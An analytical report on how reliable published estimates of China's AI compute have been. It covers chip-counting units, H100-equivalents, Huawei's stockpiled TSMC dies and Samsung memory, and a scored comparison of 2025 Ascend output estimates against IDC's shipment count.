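# The track record of published estimates of China's AI compute

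## What is being counted, and what can check a count

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run AI models. The best known is the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. China's leading equivalents are the Ascend 910B and 910C, made by the telecoms and electronics company Huawei. Since 2023, research groups, banks, market trackers, chip companies and US officials have published figures for how many AI chips China buys, makes, smuggles and holds, and these figures often differ widely. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public dataset of AI chip sales, collected figures for Huawei's 2025 output that ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

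Outsiders have to estimate because most of the people who know the numbers keep them private. Chip companies rarely disclose unit sales, and smugglers have reason to hide theirs. Cloud companies do not reveal how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers for a figure for its April 2026 count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and none would give one. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has not issued its annual public reports on trade with China since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

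Those controls determine much of what there is to count. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. The US restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia followed with the H20, which has far less arithmetic power. Under both rounds China could still buy most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, until a December 2024 rule ended this, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. In April 2025 the US told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 too, according to Caixin Global's (2025) chronology. (The Congressional Research Service has May in one table, but its own footnote cites an April filing by Nvidia.) The US then approved H20 sales in August 2025, and in November 2026 it required licences for advanced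 chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, a rule that takes effect after 90 days, as reported in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

### Dies, shipments and stocks

The word "chip" can refer to a die, a package or a card. A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. A packaging plant then joins one or more processor dies to their memory to make a package. In most unit counts, "chip" means a package. A card is a circuit board that carries one package, or occasionally more, and goes into a server. The 910B has one main processor die and the 910C has two, so a million good dies are enough for a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs, though somewhat fewer will work because some fail during packaging.

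In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that put shipments of the company's Blackwell chips outside China at 6 million. Small print on the slide made clear that he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two large dies, so Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million packages. Revenue-based estimates can contain a similar error. They divide a company's sales by an average price per chip, but an eight-chip H100 server sells for roughly 38 per cent more than its eight chips would. Dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip therefore overstates the count by about that much.

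A second source of confusion is the stage at which chips are counted. Capacity is what a factory could make, production is what it did make, shipments are what left for customers, and installed chips are the ones running in a data centre. These can differ quite a lot within one year. The Chinese designer Cambricon reported producing 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436. Time lags matter more than unsold inventory. Epoch AI's work on Huawei's roadmap allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes another four from sale to deployment. On those assumptions, a chip whose memory entered the factory in April would not be running until January. A count of wafers started in 2025 and a count of chips switched on in 2025 would therefore mostly cover different chips,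 and both could be correct. Published figures do not always keep the stages separate. For example, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's "production" for 2024 at 507,000 units "shipped".

Stock is everything held at a date, while flow is what arrives over a period. An undated stock figure is nearly as misleading as one that confuses the two. World computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, two accurate stock figures taken six months apart differ by a factor of 1.8. China's stock may grow at a different rate, but the date still matters. "Stock" also usually means cumulative sales. Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for chips that have failed or been retired, on the grounds that recent purchases far exceed old ones, and ChinaTalk makes none either.

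Estimates also have to account for where the chips are. Until the new licensing rule, Chinese companies could legally rent abroad the advanced Nvidia chips they could not legally import. Tencent, for instance, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Rented computing makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's national total and is the part its author trusts least. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers have a reasonable idea of the hardware China makes and acquires, but very little idea of what it rents. Chips that Chinese companies buy may also be outside China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that when Nvidia's H200 reached Chinese buyers in August 2026, most of each company's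 licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

### The H100-equivalent

An H20 and a B200 are both one chip, but the second can do some seventeen times as many operations per second. To add unlike chips together, most estimators now convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI defines the unit this way:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

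"8-bit" refers to how finely the chip represents each number. The peaks are "dense" ones, which exclude the doubling that some advertised figures get from skipping zeros. For an H100 the peak is about 1,980 trillion operations per second. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count implies about 1,520 trillion for a 910C, or 0.77 of an H100, so its 650,000 910Cs come to about 499,000 H100e. The same count has China buying 1.5 million H20s, more than twice the number of 910Cs, but at about 0.15 H100e each they come to only 224,000, less than half the 910C total.

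The ratios below follow from ChinaTalk's conversions, except the one for the B200, which is Epoch AI's.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 0.26 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |

The two decimal places in the Chinese rows overstate how precisely those values are known. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C and assumes that it is double the 16-bit one. For the 910B, sources give 8-bit peaks from 560 to 800 trillion operations per second, because Huawei sells several variants under one name. It did the same with the original Ascend 910, which came in five models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Depending on which peak is used, 600,000 910Bs equal between 170,000 and 243,000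 H100e, even if the chip count is exact. When an estimate and its check are both available as numbers of chips, it is safer to compare those.

The larger problem is that the H100e measures only arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch data from its memory, and this often limits its speed when it runs a finished model for users (inference). The H20 is the extreme case. Nvidia cut its arithmetic performance but gave it about 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, against 3.35 for the H100, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Measured by bandwidth, those 1.5 million H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their H100e figure. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using only Chinese-made memory, would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 by arithmetic but 3.2 per cent by bandwidth.

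H100e counts also omit factors that put Chinese chips at a disadvantage. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers get less of the chips' rated performance. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* adds that 8-bit performance figures leave out the faster 4-bit mode of Nvidia's newest chips, and that many weak chips have to exchange more data over a network that is slower than any chip's own memory. An H100e total is therefore a fair way to add up hardware purchases but a poor guide to which country could train the better model.

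### Evidence that can check an estimate

Accounts and unit counts from the company that sold the chips are the best check on an estimate, and can settle a dispute immediately. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's in-house accelerator; a month later, Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. But some company figures, such as those on an executive's slide, are unaudited. Unit counts can also mix different kinds of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon's 117,436 units include several thousand cheap chips for small devices. Most importantly, a seller's accounts cover the sale, not what happened to the chip afterwards. If a distributor in Singapore buys servers and illegally sends them on to China, Nvidia's accounts still show an ordinary sale to Singapore.

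Physical teardowns rank next, but only for establishing who made the parts in a package. One teardown of a 910C found processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. This matters a good deal to anyone who had taken Ascend output as a measure of Chinese manufacturing. A teardown cannot show how many chips were made, and the next batch may have different parts.

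Court documents contain quantities, often with dates, models and prices. These are allegations until a court accepts them, and they cover only the people who got caught, so they work as a lower bound. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up indictments and investigative reporting and reached nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Its 90% interval for all smuggling, the range estimated to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure, runs from about the same number to 1.6 million. Because this evidence arrives case by case, a single case can shift an estimate considerably. News of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

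Trade statistics are official and regular, and they can show when declared trade suddenly jumps or stops. However, they seldom separate AI accelerators from other electronics, and they do not track goods that travel through a third country. The Congressional Research Service notes the third-country problem in its own figures on American chip-making equipment.

Market trackers such as IDC, whose shipment count is one of the checks on Huawei's output in 2025, compile numbers from vendors, distributors and their own models. They may well have better access than anyone else outside the companies, but readers cannot see how they reach their numbers. Epoch AI notes that the outside analysts it uses for Cambricon do not publish their models. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million accelerators in 2024, but Epoch AI could not tell how many of each type the estimate included,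 and the types differ threefold in power.

Later and better models come last among the checks. A model built in 2026 draws on more evidence than one built in 2024, but it can inherit the earlier one's mistakes. Satellite imagery only partly avoids this problem. Cottier and Bye estimated the power supply of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the cooling equipment visible on its roofs, which is independent evidence. But to get from power to chips, they relied on Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales. Their result, 81,000 H100e, has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, which is narrow enough to show that the sales figures are plausible but too wide to reveal an error of, say, 30 per cent.

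Agreement between models is suspect for the same reason. ChinaTalk took its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, which relied heavily on SemiAnalysis for the 910C, so the three publications' similar figures are closer to one estimate than three. Agreement between separate methods is stronger evidence, but not proof. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* worked from what Chinese AI companies would need, without sight of the supply-side count, and reached almost the same total. Its author warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

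### Scoring

The simplest score is the original estimate divided by the later figure. Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate scores 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or 1.8, which is 80 per cent above the later figure. Its revenue-based model of Nvidia was much closer to Huang's disclosures, scoring 1.08 for the Hopper generation (4.3 million chips against 4 million) and 0.85 for Blackwell (2.54 million against 3 million). Scores of 2 and 0.5 are equally large errors in opposite directions. Sometimes the later figure is itself an estimate. If it could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, a score of 1.3 is no evidence that the original estimate was wrong.

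An estimate given as a range can be checked by whether the later figure fell inside it, but that test alone favors wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 17,500 and 780,000 chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is about 45 times the bottom, so almost any later figure would fall inside it. The range may honestly reflect how little anyone knew, but a policymaker could not have told from it whether smuggling was a minor problem or the main source of supply. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, so a later figure that falls inside one is stronger evidence of accuracy. If someone publishes many 90% intervals, about one in ten should miss, and a perfect record would suggest that the ranges were too wide.

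An accurate estimate deserves more credit the earlier it was published. SemiAnalysis published its figure of 805,000 Ascends for 2025 in September of that year. If shipments were even through the year, two thirds had already gone out, and an error of half in the forecast for the remaining third would have changed the total by only a sixth. The figure still took skill, because outsiders could not directly observe shipments in the first eight months either. But an estimate made in January had to allow for events that had not yet happened, including the April licence requirement for the H20, which pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic chips. For the same reason, it is fairest to score the first published figure rather than a later revision.

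## Foreign-made dies and memory that Huawei stockpiled

Huawei designs its Ascend chips in China, but it has relied on foreign factories for many of the parts. By the end of 2024, it had obtained millions of processor dies from TSMC and a large stock of high-bandwidth memory, most of it from Samsung. SemiAnalysis calls the stock of dies Huawei's "die bank". These dies let Huawei keep finishing chips after TSMC stopped supplying it, so an estimate based only on what Chinese factories could make was likely to be too low.

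### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US sanctions took full effect. Its factories use American equipment, so US export rules can apply to the chips they make. The dies went through Sophgo, a chip designer spun off in 2020 from the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Sophgo ordered a die from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. According to industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), a third party in such an arrangement places the order and ships the chips to China, where packaging plants turn them into AI processors.

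The Canadian firm TechInsights exposed the arrangement in October 2024, after it took apart at least one Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC die inside, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). A Taiwanese official quoted in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) said TSMC had by then halted shipments to the customer, having discovered the diversion on 11 October. Reuters identified the customer as Sophgo later that month, in a story carried by The Edge Malaysia. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, and Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules.

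The US government then closed the route more generally. Li reported in *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China* that it had ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to China from 11 November. In January 2025, the government put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei. Sophgo's wafer orders at TSMC fell to zero in 2025, according to supply-chain sources cited in Chen's *Weekly news roundup* (2025).

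Sophgo may not have been the only intermediary. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Cuts Off Chip Clients Over Huawei Links* (2024) summarises a Nikkei report that TSMC stopped supplying at least two chip developers over suspected links to Huawei. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis passed on a rumour that another company was still getting wafers to Huawei, but said it could not verify this. TSMC later said, according to Notebookcheck, that the die in a dismantled 910C was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. TSMC has an obvious interest in saying so, but its account fits the collapse in Sophgo's orders.

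### Counting the dies

When the story broke, nobody outside the companies could say how large the diversion was. The Korea Times (2024) noted that the duration, size and scope of the customer's dealings with TSMC were unknown.

The first count came in March 2025 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen wrote that TSMC had made "more than 2 million" Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. Allen based this on what unnamed government officials had told CSIS. At two dies each, that would be enough for a million 910Cs, but industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. A Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, called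 the dies chips in its headline. Readers who took these to be 910Cs would overestimate the number by a factor of two or more.

Allen testified to a House subcommittee the following month and gave no number. The written testimony, *DeepSeek*, refers only to "a strategically significant quantity" of chips. It is a shortened version of the report, so the omission is weak evidence that Allen had come to doubt the report's number.

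On 8 April 2025, Reuters reported a higher figure from Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. He said that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei (Reuters story as published in Claims Journal, 2025). Eight days later, SemiAnalysis published its own count of 2.9 million in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). By September, SemiAnalysis was giving the count as "more than 2.9M".

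SemiAnalysis said that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The sum works exactly:

800,000 + (2 × 1,050,000) = 2,900,000

The estimate of 1.05 million 910Cs doesn't allow for packaging losses, so it could be a good deal too high even if the die count is right. If a quarter of the chips failed, as CSIS's sources said, Huawei would get about 790,000.

Patel and colleagues also wrote that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo. This total is only a weak check on the die count, because the price Sophgo paid per wafer is not public. CSIS estimates that about 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer. If all of them worked, 2.9 million dies would take about 36,000 wafers, and the total would imply a price of $13,800 each. If only 41.5 per cent worked, which is the defect-free share CSIS gives for Nvidia's processors at TSMC in 2020, they would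 take about 87,000 wafers, at $5,700 each.

The $500 million figure may not be separate evidence. Reuters had just reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, under rules that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. A $1 billion fine at that maximum would correspond to $500 million in transactions, and SemiAnalysis compared the two figures.

There are three counts, and the last two nearly agree. It is hard to tell how independent they are, because neither Heim nor SemiAnalysis showed how they reached their number, and Heim had commented on a draft of the CSIS report. CSIS's "more than 2 million" is 0.69 times SemiAnalysis's 2.9 million, but it is a minimum, so the two figures are consistent. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, gives a figure of over 3 million, but this covers TSMC dies for Chinese firms'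 AI efforts in general, so it is not a fourth count of Huawei's stock.

An official finding could settle the matter. When the Commerce Department accuses a company of breaking export rules, it usually sends a letter with the dates and value of the alleged violations. No such letter to TSMC was public when Reuters reported on the investigation, and none appears to have become public since. Reuters described the $1 billion fine only as a possibility, but SemiAnalysis and Notebookcheck wrote as if the department had already imposed it.

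### What a teardown can show

After its work on the 910B, TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the newer 910C. The results became public in October. TechInsights found the TSMC dies and older-generation memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

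This is strong evidence of where the parts came from, because factories leave distinctive structures in the silicon. According to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, TechInsights matched the main 910B die to one particular version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Huawei's statement that it had made nothing through TSMC since 2020 could therefore be true only in the narrow sense that somebody else had placed the orders.

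The teardowns are much weaker evidence of how many Ascends had TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies, but they didn't say how many chips this was. If 74 per cent of all Ascends had TSMC dies and the rest had dies from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, ten chips picked at random would all have TSMC dies about one time in twenty. Chips that reach a laboratory are also not picked at random, and several may come from the same batch or reseller.

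Even a perfect sample would show only the share of Ascends that contained TSMC dies. If that share were 90 per cent, the number of such Ascends would still depend on the total, which nobody had measured, and it would leave out any dies still in storage.

### The memory stockpile

Huawei had more warning about memory than about dies. News of the American plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, four months before the rule came out. CSIS's industry sources said that Huawei used the time to stockpile enough memory for at least a year of its expected production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. Converting that estimate to a quantity of memory requires production plans that only Huawei knew.

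SemiAnalysis put a number on it. A 910C needs eight stacks of memory, and by SemiAnalysis's count China had procured 13 million. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the single month between the announcement of the controls and the date they took full effect. The other 1.6 million came from other suppliers and by other routes. Dividing the total by eight gives the number of chips the stockpile could support:

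13 million ÷ 8 = 1.625 million 910Cs

SemiAnalysis rounds this to 1.6 million. As with the dies, the figure allows for no losses. If a quarter of the packages fail and Huawei cannot recover their memory, 13 million stacks would yield only about 1.2 million working chips. The calculation also assumes that every stack goes into a 910C, although by SemiAnalysis's figures most of the Ascends shipped in 2024 were 910Bs.

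It isn't entirely clear whether Huawei held all of this memory. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had stockpiled the 13 million stacks. In September it wrote that China had procured them, and that Samsung's Chinese customers had funnelled their purchases to Huawei. If other Chinese chip designers kept some of the stacks, Huawei would have enough for fewer than 1.6 million packages.

The total also stayed at 13 million from April to September, although SemiAnalysis had described memory still reaching China after the ban. The controls covered memory sold on its own but not memory attached to a permitted chip. According to SemiAnalysis, the distributor CoAsia Electronics sent Samsung memory to a design company called Faraday, which had it packaged with a cheap processor and shipped it to China. Buyers there could melt the solder and remove the memory. SemiAnalysis cited a jump in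 CoAsia's revenue as evidence, and later said the revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed the trade. CoAsia's revenue is public evidence of these later shipments, but it doesn't verify the much larger purchases of December 2024.

There is less evidence for the memory count than for the die count. SemiAnalysis's figure is the only published total in stacks, and teardowns of the 910C confirm only that Samsung and SK Hynix were among the suppliers.

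### SMIC's yield and the dies the models missed

Before these stockpiles came to light, the natural way to estimate Ascend production was to take the number of wafers SMIC could process, guess what share went to Ascends, and multiply by the number of good dies per wafer. That last number depends on the yield, which the published estimates disagree about.

In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two anonymous people, reported that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40 per cent. Two weeks later, CSIS's industry sources said this was wrong and the yield was still 20 per cent, or about 16 good dies out of the 80 on each wafer. Both figures could describe the same wafers if the newspaper's sources counted dies that worked but fell short of full performance, as CSIS suggested they might have.

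A yield of 20 per cent is poor but plausible for a die this large, because defects fall more or less at random across a wafer and a larger die is more likely to contain one. CSIS put SMIC's yield on Huawei's much smaller phone processors at 50 to 70 per cent.

By September 2025 SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about SMIC. It called its yield assumption conservative and put it below TSMC's yield, but the assumption was probably higher than CSIS's 20 per cent. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies that year, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At a 20 per cent yield, or 16 good dies per wafer, that would take about 13,000 wafers a month. CSIS had put SMIC's entire 7-nanometre production at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected advanced capacity to reach 45,000 by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis also said that Ascends got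 a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a yield of only 20 per cent.

SemiAnalysis wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies per month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if every one works. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a more plausible figure of several million chips a year. The same article works through an example with a yield below 50 per cent, but that yield is illustrative and isn't evidence that SMIC's actual yield had risen to nearly half.

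Leaving out Huawei's stockpiled dies could distort an estimate more than getting the yield wrong by a factor of two. Suppose that SMIC gave a tenth of those 20,000 monthly wafers to Ascends for a year. At 20 per cent yield, it would make 384,000 good dies, enough for 192,000 910Cs, of which about 144,000 would survive packaging. At 40 per cent yield, about 288,000 would survive. Now suppose that Huawei also used half of its 2.9 million TSMC dies that year. At the same packaging losses, these would add about 544,000 chips. An estimate that assumed the lower yield and omitted the TSMC dies would be 144,000, when the real total was 688,000. Assuming the higher yield instead would close only about a quarter of the gap.

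The tenth and the half are hypothetical, but the die bank was large compared with Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis's shipment estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei's Ascend chips needed roughly 2 to 2.2 million dies, before packaging losses. In principle, Huawei could have taken all of them from the die bank and used none from SMIC.

The stockpile makes annual estimates harder even for someone who knows about it. A factory model can estimate the most dies that can be made in a year, but Huawei could use its finished dies quickly or slowly, as long as it had memory to go with them. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. Huawei's growth up to then had drawn on this one-time supply, so projecting that growth forward would overestimate what SMIC could sustain.

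## Huawei's output in 2025

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it sells. The closest thing to an outside count comes from IDC figures that Reuters reported in April 2026. According to the report, which Khaleej Times ran as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026), vendors shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of these, of which around 812,000, or roughly half, were Huawei's. Estimates for Huawei made during the year had ranged from 200,000 to 1 million.

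IDC's figure is also an estimate and could well be off by 10 or 20 per cent. An error of that size could change which of the better estimates looks most accurate, but it would matter very little for the worst ones, which were too low by a factor of two to four.

### The estimates, from February to December

According to Tsai and Li of the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei planned to make 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs that year. The report put Huawei's 2024 output at 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs. The planned total of 400,000 is half of IDC's count for 2025 because the report started from a lower figure for 2024; SemiAnalysis's figure for that year is two and a half times as high. The plan was to double output, while SemiAnalysis's figure for 2024 and IDC's for 2025 imply growth of 60 per cent.

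Mizuho Securities, a Japanese brokerage, came much closer in May. Saleem, in *Mizuho*, quotes its analyst Vijay Rakesh as estimating combined output of the 910A, 910B and 910C at "potentially" more than 700,000 units. The estimate was an aside in a note about Nvidia, and the only supporting figure Rakesh gave was a yield of about 30 per cent at SMIC. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), published on 18 May, omitted the "more than". Rakesh was optimistic about Nvidia's shares, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's output.

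The Wall Street Journal gave the most accurate of the early figures. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (5 June 2025), the newspaper reported that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs that year. The customers included state telecoms companies and ByteDance. The figure was for planned deliveries, so its accuracy depended on Huawei keeping to its plan.

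TrendForce compared that number with a much lower one from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who had said that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. In TrendForce's summary, "advanced" included smartphone processors as well as AI chips. The figure can't be right under that definition, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, as Epoch AI notes.

On 12 June, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified to a House subcommittee. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Bill Huizenga, who chaired the hearing, asked whether 200,000 was the government's formal figure, and whether it covered Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler answered that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of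 them would go to companies in China. Within about a week, two officials had used the same number for two different quantities. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) then reported Kessler's ceiling as a forecast of 200,000.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025) records that the hearing was about the bureau's budget. Kessler was asking for $303 million, the bureau's largest request ever, according to Nimitz Tech's *Hearing 6-12-25* (2025). A low figure for Huawei suggested that export controls worked, but Kessler also needed Congress to think the problem was serious. He told members not to take "too much comfort" from the number, because China was catching up quickly.

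In September, SemiAnalysis called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and instead estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, leaving 152,000 910Bs. It showed more of its reasoning than anyone else, working from SMIC's wafers and the TSMC dies through to the supply of memory. SemiAnalysis also campaigns openly for tighter controls on memory. A high figure for 2025 and a low one for 2026 both helped its case, since together they showed how much Huawei could make with foreign parts and how much less it would make without them.

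Epoch AI also records an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein of 350,000 of each model. Bernstein's total was 13 per cent below SemiAnalysis's, but it included just over half as many 910Cs.

Bloomberg's sources gave an even lower number for the 910C. They said, in a report carried by The Japan Times, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double its 2025 level, which puts 2025 at around 300,000. This figure excludes the 910B, so it is not comparable with IDC's total. JP Morgan's estimate of 600,000 to 650,000, reported in Tom's Hardware, is not comparable either, because it counts dies made by Chinese producers, adjusted to a standard size of 700 square millimetres. Dividing it by IDC's 812,000 would give about 0.77, but that ratio would not measure the estimate's accuracy.

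Nvidia's estimate was the only one well above IDC's. During 2025 the company gave the US government a report warning that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed shut out of China. According to The Wire China, which reviewed the report, it put Huawei's 2025 sales at 1 million AI chips. Nvidia did no new modelling and cited CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several Wall Street firms, including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. Bernstein's total was 700,000 and SemiAnalysis's was 805,000, so Nvidia either went above those two or used another number, such as SemiAnalysis's estimate that SMIC would make enough dies for a million 910Cs.

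Nvidia wanted permission to sell to China, and in December President Trump announced that it could sell the H200 there. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who supports the export controls, told The Wire China that Nvidia had badly damaged its credibility in Congress. But Nvidia's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was much closer to IDC's than the Commerce Department's was.

The same month, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argued that Trump's decision was a mistake. He had earlier helped design the chip controls as a national security official. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he took 400,000 910Cs as the median case for 2025 and 800,000 as a "very aggressive" one. IDC's count four months later was slightly above the aggressive case.

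| Date | Estimator | Figure for 2025 | What it covers | Basis | Divided by IDC's 812,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Financial Times | 400,000 | Planned 910Bs and 910Cs | Industry sources | 0.49 |
| May 2025 | Mizuho | "700k+" | 910A, 910B and 910C units | Analyst's estimate, little working shown | 0.86 |
| By June 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Over 800,000 | Planned deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs | Press report | 0.99 |
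| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | "At or below 200,000" | Capacity to produce Ascends | No method given | 0.25 |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Units, including 653,000 910Cs | Supply-chain model | 0.99 |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 700,000 | Units, half of them 910Cs | Analyst's estimate | 0.86 |
| Late 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 | 910Cs only | People familiar with Huawei's plans | Not comparable |
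| 2025 | JP Morgan | 600,000–650,000 | Dies made in China | Analyst's estimate | Not comparable |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 1 million | Chips sold | Compiled from outside estimates | 1.23 |
| December 2025 | McGuire, median | 400,000 | 910Cs | Scenario from public estimates | 0.49 |
| December 2025 | McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 910Cs | Double the median | 0.99 |

### What the Commerce Department may have been counting

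Kessler estimated capacity, while IDC counted shipments. Shipments should normally be lower than capacity, so this difference makes Kessler's estimate look worse. Chips left over from 2024 could explain the gap only if Huawei had more than 600,000 of them, which is more than SemiAnalysis thinks it shipped in all of 2024.

Kessler may have meant only the 910C, the more advanced chip. The 200,000 figure would then be 67% of the 300,000 from Bloomberg's sources, a much smaller error, but only 31% of SemiAnalysis's 653,000. However, Kessler referred to Ascend chips in general, and Huizenga had asked specifically what the figure covered. Confusing dies with packages wouldn't explain the low figure either, because 200,000 dies would be enough for only 100,000 910Cs.

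The best explanation, suggested by Epoch AI, is that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Taken literally, this would give a number far below 200,000, because almost no Ascend chips in 2025 could have had Chinese memory. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory maker, was still a year from producing high-bandwidth memory in any reasonable volume. The explanation works only if it refers to processor dies and allows for imported memory.

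On that reading, 200,000 is plausible. To make 200,000 910Cs when a quarter fail in packaging, Huawei needs about 533,000 good dies. CSIS's industry sources described 16 good dies per wafer. At that rate, SMIC would have to commit about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14 per cent of CSIS's estimate of its 7-nanometre production. JP Morgan's estimate of 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies also supports the figure. Those dies would yield between 225,000 and 244,000 working 910Cs, and fewer if some of them belonged to other Chinese designers.

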